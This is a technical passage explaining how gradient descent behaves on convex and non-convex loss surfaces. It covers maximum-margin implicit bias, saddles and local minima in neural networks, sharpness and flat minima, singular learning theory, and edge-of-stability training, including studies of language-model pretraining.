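If a straight boundary does separate the classes, the loss has no minimum. For example, if the data are a "no" at x = −1 and a "yes" at x = 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. A larger w always gives a lower loss, so w grows for as long as training continues. With a learning rate of 1 and a start at zero, w is about 3 after 20 steps and about 10 after 22,000. The models at these two points classify every case the same way, but for a new case at x = 0.2 the first gives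 a 65 per cent probability of "yes" and the second 88 per cent. If a lender used this probability to set an interest rate, the rate would depend partly on how long the model was trained.

With two or more inputs, the direction of w also matters, because it fixes the angle of the boundary. Many boundaries may separate the training data perfectly, and the loss can approach zero along any of them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless ends up with one direction, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small learning rate. The parameters grow as

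w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) is a remainder that becomes negligible by comparison. The vector ŵ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

The reason is that examples far from the boundary soon stop contributing to the gradient. Suppose one example is twice as far from the boundary as another. When w·x reaches 10 for the nearer example, it is 20 for the farther one, which then contributes about 22,000 times less to the gradient. In the long run, only the nearest examples determine the boundary.

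Training converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Over t steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance to that direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance. The theorem therefore describes the limit of training better than it describes any particular run.

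The result also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, which is popular and adapts the learning rate for each parameter, leads training towards a different boundary. The boundary also depends on how developers add an intercept. If they treat it as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent finds the widest margin in the enlarged space, which generally gives a different boundary in the original one. So the dataset and the loss determine the classifier's limit only in combination with the optimiser.

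When the classes overlap, the finite minimum is unique, but a high learning rate can keep gradient descent from reaching it. In an experiment by Meng and colleagues with 12 random examples and a learning rate of 35, a run from large starting weights ended in a cycle of two settings, and a run from small ones ended in a cycle of eight. Gradient descent always converges to the minimum if the learning rate is below 2/β. Above that, it may still converge if it starts near the minimum. With more than one input, however, there are datasets on which it can end in a cycle if it starts farther away, even at learning rates at which the minimum is stable. On separable data, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction at any learning rate, but developers often do not know beforehand whether their data are separable.

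### Support vector machines, Gaussian processes and decision trees

A support vector machine finds the maximum-margin boundary directly, by solving a convex problem with constraints. *Lagrange Multipliers and Duality with Applications to Constrained Support Vector Machine* (2025) proves that this solution is unique when the data are separable. The boundary can also be written as a weighted combination of training examples, but these weights are unique only under an additional condition. Two programs could therefore find the same boundary but give weight to different examples. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) shows that versions that predict numbers have unique weights but may not have a unique intercept, and it adds a tie-breaking rule to select one.

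A Gaussian process predicts a new output from the training outputs, giving more influence to examples with similar inputs. If the developers fix the measure of similarity and the assumed level of noise, the predictions follow from a set of linear equations with one solution. More often, they also fit these settings to the data. Roscher and colleagues point out that this turns a design decision into part of the algorithm. Fitting the settings also weakens the guarantee of a single solution, because the search is generally not convex. The model may fit a bump in the data as a real pattern at one local optimum and dismiss it as noise at another.

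The common CART method for training decision trees always ends, and if it has a fixed rule for ties, it always produces the same tree from the same data. As Räz (2022) describes it in *ML Interpretability*, the program tries every possible way to split the data in two on a single input, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this within each part. When the tree reaches a set size, the program prunes branches that add too little accuracy. Lipton's description of error surfaces and convergence does not fit decision trees.

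But the program never changes a split once it is made, so the tree may not be the best one of its size. Suppose the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two switches is on. Splitting on either switch alone leaves half yeses and half noes on both sides, so no first split helps. Two levels of splits would classify every case correctly, but a program that stops when no split improves the tree would never find them. Greedy tree-building is therefore reproducible, but its result depends on the order in which the program makes its decisions. The finished tree shows that order, except for any branches that the program pruned.

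### Retraining on unseen data

Lipton's claim about linear models covers unseen datasets, which matters when a system retrains itself. Convexity carries over to new data, but the rest of the claim depends on conditions that new data may not meet.

Suppose a program refits the line every night by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.3. One night the data include a fourth point at x = 10. The largest curvature jumps from 5.5 to 29, the limit on the learning rate drops from 0.36 to 0.07, and the run diverges. On another night every example has x = 2, so the data determine the prediction at x = 2 but not the slope, and the slope the program returns depends on its starting point. If the program instead fits a logistic regression each night and the classes in a small batch of loans are separable, the weights grow until the program stops.

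These problems can all be prevented. The program can solve the equations for a line directly, or it can set the learning rate from the data. The sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, 17/3 in the original example, is never smaller than the largest curvature, so any learning rate below 2 divided by this sum is safe. A ridge penalty ensures a single solution even when inputs are redundant or classes are separable. With these precautions, Lipton's claim is true for any finite dataset, apart from rounding errors. Otherwise it holds only under certain conditions, but being able to check many of these before each run is still a considerable advantage.

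However, a unique solution for each dataset can still vary a great deal from one dataset to the next. If the third point were (3, 3) instead of (3, 2), the slope would be 1 rather than 1/2. For strongly convex losses, Weissmann bounds the expected squared distance between the solution for N random examples and the ideal solution for the whole population by

B / (μ²N)

where B limits how much individual gradients vary at the ideal solution. More data help, but a small μ hurts. A nearly flat direction thus makes training slow and can also make its result sensitive to the choice of examples.

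### What a unique solution leaves open

Why people can understand certain finished models is a separate question, and Räz sets training aside to answer it. In a linear model, a given change in an input has the same effect on the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A small decision tree lacks this regularity, but it divides the inputs into a few regions that are easy to describe. Neither property depends on how the developers found the model. A line with w = 1/2 and b = 2/3 would be just as interpretable if someone had guessed those values. Conversely, a Gaussian process with fixed settings has a provably unique solution but can still be hard to understand, because each prediction may combine thousands of training examples.

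A unique solution can be wrong. If the 2 in the third point was a typing error for 3, least squares still converges reliably, but to the wrong slope. Weissmann separates the training problem from how well a model predicts new cases, and the convergence theorems apply only to training. For example, the line that best fits three points between x = 1 and x = 3 may be useless for predicting y at x = 10.

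The solution may also be a poor guide to action. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low. Proving that training had converged to a unique minimum would not have revealed the problem, since the minimum reflected the data accurately.

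People sometimes change their behaviour in response to a model. The company behind FICO credit scores has reported that it trains its models with logistic regression, partly because such models are interpretable. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs, by regularly asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their scores without making them any better able to repay.

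## What does the error surface of a neural network look like?

A linear model fitted by least squares has an error surface with a single valley. A network can lose this property as soon as it has a hidden unit, meaning an intermediate value between the input and the output. The smallest example multiplies the input by a weight a, and then multiplies the result by a weight b:

output = abx

If the only training example is x = 1 with the correct answer 1, half the squared error is

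L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Like the house-price model, this network can represent only straight lines through zero, but the slope is the product ab instead of w. Its error surface is not convex. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of zero, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 0.5.

The gradient is zero at (0, 0), but the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss rises if a and b move in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction, so the surface is saddle-shaped there. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) converges to the saddle. Runs from almost any other starting point move past it, and with a small learning rate, the initial sign of a + b determines whether both weights end up positive or both negative.

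The minima form a curve, ab = 1, with two branches. At every point on it, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction along the curve, in which the loss does not change. The other eigenvalue is the sharpness, the curvature in the steepest direction. It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼), although both settings compute the same function. (The difference matters to gradient descent, which can settle only where the sharpness is low enough for its learning rate.)

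Larger networks have the same kind of symmetry. Many of them use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the network's output. Swapping hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) study a small classifier of handwritten digits with 64 hidden tanh units in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*. These units have about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and flipping the signs of individual units raises the number of equivalent settings to about 10¹⁰⁸.

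All these copies are interchangeable for users, like the two equivalent settings of the tanh network for house prices. Minima with a higher loss would be a more serious problem.

### Saddle points and local minima

A point with zero gradient is a critical point. In one dimension, nearly every critical point is a peak or a minimum. In many dimensions, most are saddles, because a minimum must curve upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a network with ten parameters would have a minimum at about one critical point in a thousand, and a network with a hundred parameters at about one in 10³⁰.

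The curvatures of a real surface are not independent, so *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses a more careful theory of random surfaces by Bray and Dean. The theory predicts that almost all critical points with a high loss are saddles, and that local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on shrunken images, finding critical points with Newton's method, which is drawn to saddles as well as minima. As predicted, critical points with a higher loss had a larger share of directions in which the surface curves downward. This is only rough evidence for larger networks, and Newton's method does not sample critical points evenly.

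Many of the curvatures they measured were close to zero, so the critical points lay on plateaus where gradient descent slows down. The two-weight network also has a plateau around its saddle. In a run from (0.001, 0.001) with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 in the first 48 steps, and then to 0.01 in the next 32. A developer who stopped after 48 steps might conclude that training had reached a minimum.

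A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no ReLU or other nonlinear units, so it computes a linear function. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with squared error, every local minimum of such a network's error surface is global and every other critical point is a saddle, regardless of the number and width of the layers. The proof requires mild conditions on the data, for instance that no input is redundant. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result about minima to other convex losses without kinks, under additional conditions.

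Extra layers can still make the saddles worse. If the two-weight network gets a third weight, the loss becomes ½(abc − 1)², and the Hessian at the origin is all zeros. The loss still falls if all three weights grow together, but this can't be detected from the curvature there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights need about 9,900 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1, compared with 49 steps in the two-weight network.

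Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that whether a unit is active does not depend on the input, which it does in a real ReLU network. Safran and Shamir (2017) dropped this assumption in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They used one network with k ReLU units to generate the correct answers for random inputs, and trained a second network to match them. The second network's loss would be zero if its weights were the same as the first's. But using exact computer arithmetic, Safran and Shamir proved that for every k from 6 to 20, the surface also has local minima with a loss above zero.

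They then ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a bad local minimum.

| Units in the first network | Second network has the same number | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

An extra unit adds new directions to the surface, and one of them may lead downhill from a point that used to be a minimum. With two or more extra units, no run got trapped, although Safran and Shamir tested only networks of up to 20 units. Even the bad minima had fairly low loss. For k = 20, their loss averaged 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for a model that always predicted the average answer.

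### Hardness in theory and in practice

In 1992, Blum and Rivest proved that training can be hard even for a tiny network. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) summarises their result: training a network with two hidden units that switch on or off like a step, and a single output unit, is NP-complete. A fast method that always worked for this problem would also solve a huge range of other problems, including many in scheduling and logistics, for which nobody has found a fast method. (A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

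Finding the best weights is hard even for a single ReLU unit. The proof in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) uses a problem called set cover. An example of set cover is deciding whether k fire stations, chosen from a list of possible sites, can reach every district of a city. The proof turns each site into a weight and each district into a training example, which the unit can fit only if the weights select a site that covers the district. A method that always found the best weights quickly could therefore always solve the fire station problem quickly.

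*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) places the training of ordinary networks in a class of problems that are probably harder than NP-complete ones. A typical problem in this class is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. However, *Why ReLU?* (2026) notes that this classification assumes infinitely precise numbers. The NP-hardness of training small networks also holds for the finite-precision numbers that computers use.

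These theorems are about the worst case. Unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method works on every dataset, but a dataset that encodes a map of fire stations has little in common with a collection of photographs. The theorems also concern the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size, whereas developers accept any loss that is low enough and can add units if training gets stuck. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) notes that simple gradient methods often bring a network's training loss to almost zero, even with shuffled labels.

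According to Kawaguchi, worries about hardness once helped shrink the field of deep learning, because many researchers preferred models with convex losses. In hindsight, they gave the worst case too much weight. But success on photographs does not guarantee success on other data. Most of Safran and Shamir's runs got trapped when the two networks had the same size and more than 11 units, even though the inputs were not designed to cause trouble.

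### Slices through the surface

People cannot see a surface over millions of dimensions, so researchers plot slices of it. They start at a trained setting θ*, choose two random directions δ and η, and compute the loss at many points on the plane through them:

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

Such plots can be misleading because of the rescaling symmetry. In the two-weight network, raising b by 0.25 increases the loss to 0.03 at (1, 1) but to 0.5 at (4, ¼). A plot would show a wide valley around the first point and a narrow one around the second, even though the network computes the same function at both.

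Li and colleagues ran into this problem with a nine-layer image classifier, which they trained with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images. The small batches seemed to lead to a wide valley and the large ones to a narrow one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small batches seemed to lead to the narrow valley and the large ones to the wide one. The small batches gave a lower test error both times. The apparent widths had mostly reflected the size of the weights.

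They correct this by scaling each random direction to match the size of the weights it changes. They do this separately for each filter, the group of weights that produces one feature, and call the method filter normalisation. In the two-weight network, raising b by 25 per cent increases the loss to 0.03 at both settings.

Li and colleagues used this correction to compare image networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Without skip connections, the slices were smooth for the 20-layer network but chaotic for the deeper ones. The deeper networks also had much higher test errors or were difficult to train at all. Even the deep networks had smooth slices when skip connections were added.

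A smooth slice can miss directions in which the surface curves downward. Along a random direction, the curvature is roughly the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. At a saddle with 990 directions of curvature 1 and ten of curvature −1, nearly every random slice would look like a bowl, with a curvature of about 0.98. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated the most negative eigenvalues at many points of their plots. Jiménez-González and colleagues cite more recent studies showing that conclusions from slices can change with the task, the form of the network and its starting weights.

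### The curvature of language models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Instead of storing it, researchers compute its product with a chosen vector, which takes two rounds of differentiation, as *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) explains. Repeatedly multiplying almost any vector by the Hessian turns it towards the direction with the largest curvature in absolute terms, and the curvature in that direction is usually the sharpness. Products with random vectors give an estimate of the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

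Even this is difficult for large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that the fast attention code in these models usually cannot compute second derivatives, and that finding the sharpness may take hundreds of repetitions. Most earlier studies used networks of about 10 million parameters.

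Kalra and colleagues use a measure called critical sharpness, which takes less computation. They find the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would increase the loss, and divide 2 by that rate. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. If the surface is a simple bowl and the optimiser is plain gradient descent, the result is an average of the curvatures, weighted most heavily towards the directions in which the gradient is largest. For the line through three points, it would be 5.55 if the gradient pointed in the steep direction and 0.12 if it pointed in the shallow one. Critical sharpness can therefore miss a steep direction that the current step does not move along.

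Kalra and colleagues applied this measure to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public checkpoints. Its critical sharpness fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pretraining run and a further 50 billion tokens of more selective text. They had expected the rise because the model's developers steadily lowered the learning rate, and gradient descent can remain stable on a sharper surface when its steps are small.

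In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the largest eigenvalues directly in models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. The sharpness was very low before training, rose sharply after the first update and then fell steeply. Slices in a fixed random direction also became wider. Later in training, the valleys were wider in runs with batches of 0.49 million tokens than in runs with 7.8 million. Zhou and colleagues explain this as a trade-off: small batches make the gradient noisier, which steers training towards wide valleys, while large batches let training go deeper.

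The two studies agree that the surface around the model becomes flatter early in training. They seem to disagree about what happens later, but differences in method may explain this. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the first phase, and a measurement along the current training step may not match one along the steepest direction. Neither study covers the largest models in use, whose checkpoints are not public.

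The error surface also depends on the data. Kalra and colleagues took the pretrained OLMo-2 7B and calculated training steps for different mixtures of general web text and mathematics. For each mixture, they measured how large a step could be before it increased the loss on various tasks. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the general-text surface was about ten times as sharp in the direction of the step as the surfaces for the other tasks. A step that improved the model's performance on mathematics could therefore easily worsen its performance on general text. Mixtures with about 70 per cent general text allowed the largest steps that did not increase the loss on any task. In short training runs, mixtures with about 60 per cent general text best balanced scores on a mathematics test and a general test.

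### Paths between minima

Researchers also compare two trained networks by calculating the loss along the straight line between their parameters. The loss may rise along this line even when both networks are perfect solutions. For example, (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is 0.16. These two minima belong to the same valley, because the curve ab = 1 connects them at zero loss. A rise in loss along the straight line therefore does not prove that two minima lie in separate valleys.

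The minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) really are separate. Any route between them has to pass through a = 0, where the loss is 0.5. But they become connected if the network has a second hidden unit:

output = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x

Suppose the first unit has weights (1, 1) and the second has (0, 0). The second unit's weights can gradually grow while the first's shrink to zero, with the sum in brackets fixed at 1. The first unit's weights can then move to (−1, −1) while the second's return to zero, again with the sum fixed. The loss does not increase at any point along this path.

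Researchers have found curves of low training loss connecting large image networks trained separately from different random starts, a phenomenon known as mode connectivity. If two networks share the early part of their training, the low-loss path between them can often be a straight line. It is therefore misleading to picture the error surface of many large networks as a set of isolated valleys. But although the training loss stays low along a connecting path, models at different points on it may still give different answers to new cases.

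### How degenerate is a minimum?

A minimum is degenerate if the parameters can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. Counting the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian is a crude way to measure this, because the count is the same for a loss of w⁴ at w = 0 as for a completely flat loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, is a finer measure. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions.

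The definition uses the volume V(ε) of all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of ε, apart from a logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If the loss is w², the permitted values of w lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If it is w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A completely flat direction adds nothing to λ. A quadratic bowl with d parameters and no flat directions has λ = d/2, and degeneracy lowers λ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats a large λ as a sign of a more complex solution.

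At any minimum of the two-weight network, one direction is curved and one is flat, so λ is 1/2. This holds at both (1, 1) and (4, ¼), even though the second is eight times as sharp. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that, more generally, no smooth change of parameters affects λ.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They repeatedly change the parameters at random, favouring settings that have a low loss and lie close to the minimum w*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula for language models:

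λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. For a bowl with d parameters and no additional pull towards w*, the average excess loss is d/(2nβ), so the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value.

The samples must stay close to the minimum, but in large models they may not. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested the method on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. With the usual settings, sampling changed each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples close enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the sampling settings rather than the loss. Other researchers have applied such methods to models with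 up to 9 billion parameters, and their estimates may have similar problems.

Ji and colleagues instead accepted only samples that preserved the predictions, and measured 144 components of the model separately. They also switched components off to test how much each one contributed to matching brackets. Changes in a component's curvature from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in its contribution (median rank correlation 0.51). But much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so curvature alone is a weak guide to what a particular component does.

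### Do flat minima generalise better?

A model generalises well if its loss on new cases is close to its training loss. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima (wide valleys in the error surface) generalise better than sharp ones (narrow valleys). One common intuition is that new data shift the error surface slightly, which changes the loss more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Another is that a model in a wide valley still works with rounded weights, so a short description is enough to specify it, and models with short descriptions are less likely to have memorised their data.

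Dinh and colleagues used the rescaling symmetry to argue against this idea. In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) raises the sharpness from 2 to about 10,000 without changing any prediction. They proved that in networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units, any minimum with some curvature can be rescaled into an equivalent one that is arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the size of the low-loss region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed, doesn't help, because the region extends endlessly along the rescaling curve and has infinite volume at every minimum.

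Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a model generalises. But flatness might still help predict how well a model generalises at the minima that training actually reaches, since few runs end at a setting as lopsided as (100, 0.01). In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² almost constant, so a run that starts from small weights usually ends close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

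Several later measures account for the size of the weights. Multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it corresponds to gives the two-weight network a sharpness of 2 at every minimum. Li and colleagues found that in their normalised plots, large batches led to somewhat sharper minima and higher test errors, which is consistent with the original idea.

Larger comparisons were less encouraging. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation on over 10,000 networks. Two that combined sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.36 and 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the networks. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

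Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that part of the problem was merging sharpness and complexity into one score. They kept the two separate and compared only pairs of image networks in which one network was lower on both. That network should generalise better, and they counted how often it did not.

The result depended heavily on how far from the minimum they measured sharpness. For one type of network, with the overall size of the weights as the measure of complexity, curvature at the minimum gave the wrong ranking for 49.5 per cent of the pairs, about as bad as guessing. The average increase in loss after randomly changing each weight, typically by half its size, gave the wrong ranking for 3.4 per cent.

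The choice of complexity measure also mattered, especially when comparing networks of different types. In those comparisons, even with the wider measure of sharpness, 29.9 per cent of pairs were ranked wrongly when complexity was measured by the size of the weights. Only 2.1 per cent were ranked wrongly when it was measured by the size of the network's outputs, which no rescaling can change.

These are correlations among image classifiers, so they do not prove that flatness causes good generalisation, or that the same measures would work for language models. One exception among the image classifiers was a wide network without batch normalisation (a step that standardises the values inside a network), where all 16 combinations of measures were wrong for more than a quarter of the pairs.

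## Does the training of a neural network converge?

Training a large network often ends somewhere other than a minimum, contrary to the assumption behind the debate about flat and sharp minima. The loss, the parameters and the predictions also need not converge together. In logistic regression on separable classes, for example, the weights grow without limit while the loss approaches zero.

The two-weight network outputs abx, and its minima lie along the curve ab = 1. If a training run drifted along this curve, the weights would keep changing but every prediction would stay the same.

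The average loss can also level off while the predictions keep changing. With a learning rate of 1.1, a run from (0.5, 0.5) ends up alternating between about (1.12, 1.12) and (0.81, 0.81). The slope of its line alternates between 1.25 and 0.66, and its loss between 0.030 and 0.057, so the average loss stays at 0.043. Users would receive a different model depending on whether the run stopped after an odd or an even number of steps.

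### The learning rate and the choice of minimum

Near a minimum, an error surface usually looks like a parabola in each curved direction, so the limit on the learning rate η from the straight-line example applies there too. Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. Gradient descent can therefore settle at the minimum only if the sharpness there, which is the largest curvature, is below 2/η.

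For a straight line fitted by least squares, the curvature is the same everywhere, so a given learning rate works either everywhere on the surface or nowhere. A network's minima differ in sharpness, so the learning rate also helps determine which one gradient descent settles at. With η = 0.5, the limit on sharpness is 4. At (1, 1) the sharpness λ is 2 and the factor 1 − ηλ is zero, so a small error almost vanishes in one step. At (4, ¼) the sharpness is about 16 and the factor is about −7, so a small error changes sign and grows sevenfold at every step. Of these two minima, gradient descent can therefore settle only at (1, 1).

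A run that starts near a minimum that is too sharp may diverge or reach a flatter minimum. A run from (4, 0.26) diverges within a few steps. A run from (2.2, 0.46), which is next to a minimum with a sharpness of about 5, bounces across the valley with growing swings, and its loss rises from 0.00007 to 0.41 in 11 steps. The swings then shrink, and the run settles near (1.58, 0.63), where the sharpness is 2.9.

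Some algebra explains the escape. Each step changes the difference between the squared weights by an exact factor:

a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − η²(ab − 1)²)

Along the curve of minima, the sharpness is greatest where the two weights are most unequal. Moderate bounces make the weights more equal, which moves them towards flatter regions, and larger bounces do this faster. From (4, 0.26), however, the bounces soon become so large that the factor falls far below −1 and the weights diverge.

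### The edge of stability

Classical theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step as long as the sharpness along the way stays below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed that successful runs typically do not stay below this threshold, at least when each step uses the whole dataset.

In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 small photographs. The learning rate was 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. The sharpness climbed until it reached that limit. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Instead of diverging, the loss kept falling unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They call this regime the edge of stability.

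They also tested what was holding the sharpness down. Once a run had reached its limit of 200, they reduced the learning rate so that the limit became 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again, and stopped when the run was back at the edge. So the sharpness of a trained network can depend as much on the developer's learning rate as on the data. (With the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, the sharpness usually drops again near the end of training.)

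A developer can avoid the edge of stability with a very low learning rate, but training then takes much longer (3,700 steps instead of 1,000 in one comparison). When the researchers approximated infinitely small steps, the sharpness of a standard image network rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Nobody has yet given a general explanation of why sharpness tends to rise.

### Central flows

The two-weight network suggests why a run at the edge does not diverge: bouncing itself lowers the sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an earlier argument by Damian and others that this holds for networks in general. Let w̄ be the centre of the bouncing, u the steepest direction, x the current displacement along it and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is then approximately

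∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The displacement x keeps changing sign, so the second term averages out over several steps, but the third term does not because x² is never negative. The third term steadily pushes the sharpness down, and this push grows with the square of the size of the swings. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the swings grow until the push brings it back below the limit. The swings then shrink, the sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats.

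Cohen and colleagues replace this jagged path with a smooth one, the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². At the edge, σ² takes the one value that keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. The loss along this smooth path falls steadily even though the measured loss goes up and down, so the uneven curve a developer sees is steady progress plus the effect of the bouncing. In tests on several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the real path, whereas a flow without the sharpness term drifted away once training reached the edge.

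The derivation is informal and covers only training that uses the full dataset at each step. A central flow also needs a starting point, so it can explain the path of one run without showing that a run from a different starting point would reach the same solution.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, describes a setting in which the central flow should be exact. The loss is a steep valley with a gentle slope of size ε along its floor. The weights bounce from one step to the next, the bounces grow and shrink over roughly 1/√ε steps (100 for ε = 0.0001), and the weights move along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps (10,000 for the same ε). As ε approaches zero, the averaged path should approach the central flow. Berthier calls such results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, and notes artificial examples in which the sharpness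 does not stay within the stability limit and the prediction fails.

Few developers use plain gradient descent. They usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Both average recent gradients, a technique called momentum. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW. For Adam, sharpness is measured after rescaling each parameter by its own learning rate. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, the limit on this sharpness is 38/η instead of 2/η. The limit is higher because successive gradients point in opposite directions when the weights bounce, so averaging them cancels much of the bounce.

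In experiments with Adam, the measured sharpness stayed within a few per cent of this limit. The theory becomes less accurate as more directions reach the limit. In a long run with plain gradient descent, the distance between the predicted and real paths grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit, then doubled when a third did. Even then, the prediction was more than ten times closer to the real path than that of a flow that ignores bouncing. But the largest network in these experiments had only 157,000 parameters, and each step used all 5,000 training images.

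### Do language models train at the edge?

Language models learn from random batches of text, so the curvature of the loss varies from batch to batch even when the parameters are fixed. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore measured stability with a simulation. At a checkpoint, they replaced the real loss surface with a quadratic one that had nearly the same slope and curvature. They then ran the optimiser on it at various learning rates to find the lowest rate at which the weights diverged. A run is at the edge of stability if this critical rate is close to the learning rate used in training.

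The tests covered more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Many of the checkpoints were at the edge of stability. In one example, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Runs with small batches stayed away from the edge, and others left it when the learning rate fell far enough. At very high learning rates, training went beyond the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate, above which the simulation becomes unstable, averaged about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse.

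Cai and colleagues found that the loss surface still curved downward in some directions throughout pretraining, though usually less than a tenth as strongly as the strongest upward curvature. Gradient descent diverges at every learning rate on a quadratic surface with any downward curvature, so they had to add just enough upward curvature to their simulations to cancel it. Real training remained stable without this correction. But a point from which the surface curves downward is not a local minimum, so these models had not reached one when the researchers examined them.

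Muon is an optimiser that developers increasingly use for language models. It treats each matrix of weights as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in all the directions that the gradient covers. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small image network trained with Muon remained stable well above the limit that applies to Adam-type optimisers. The paper leaves Muon's true limit open.

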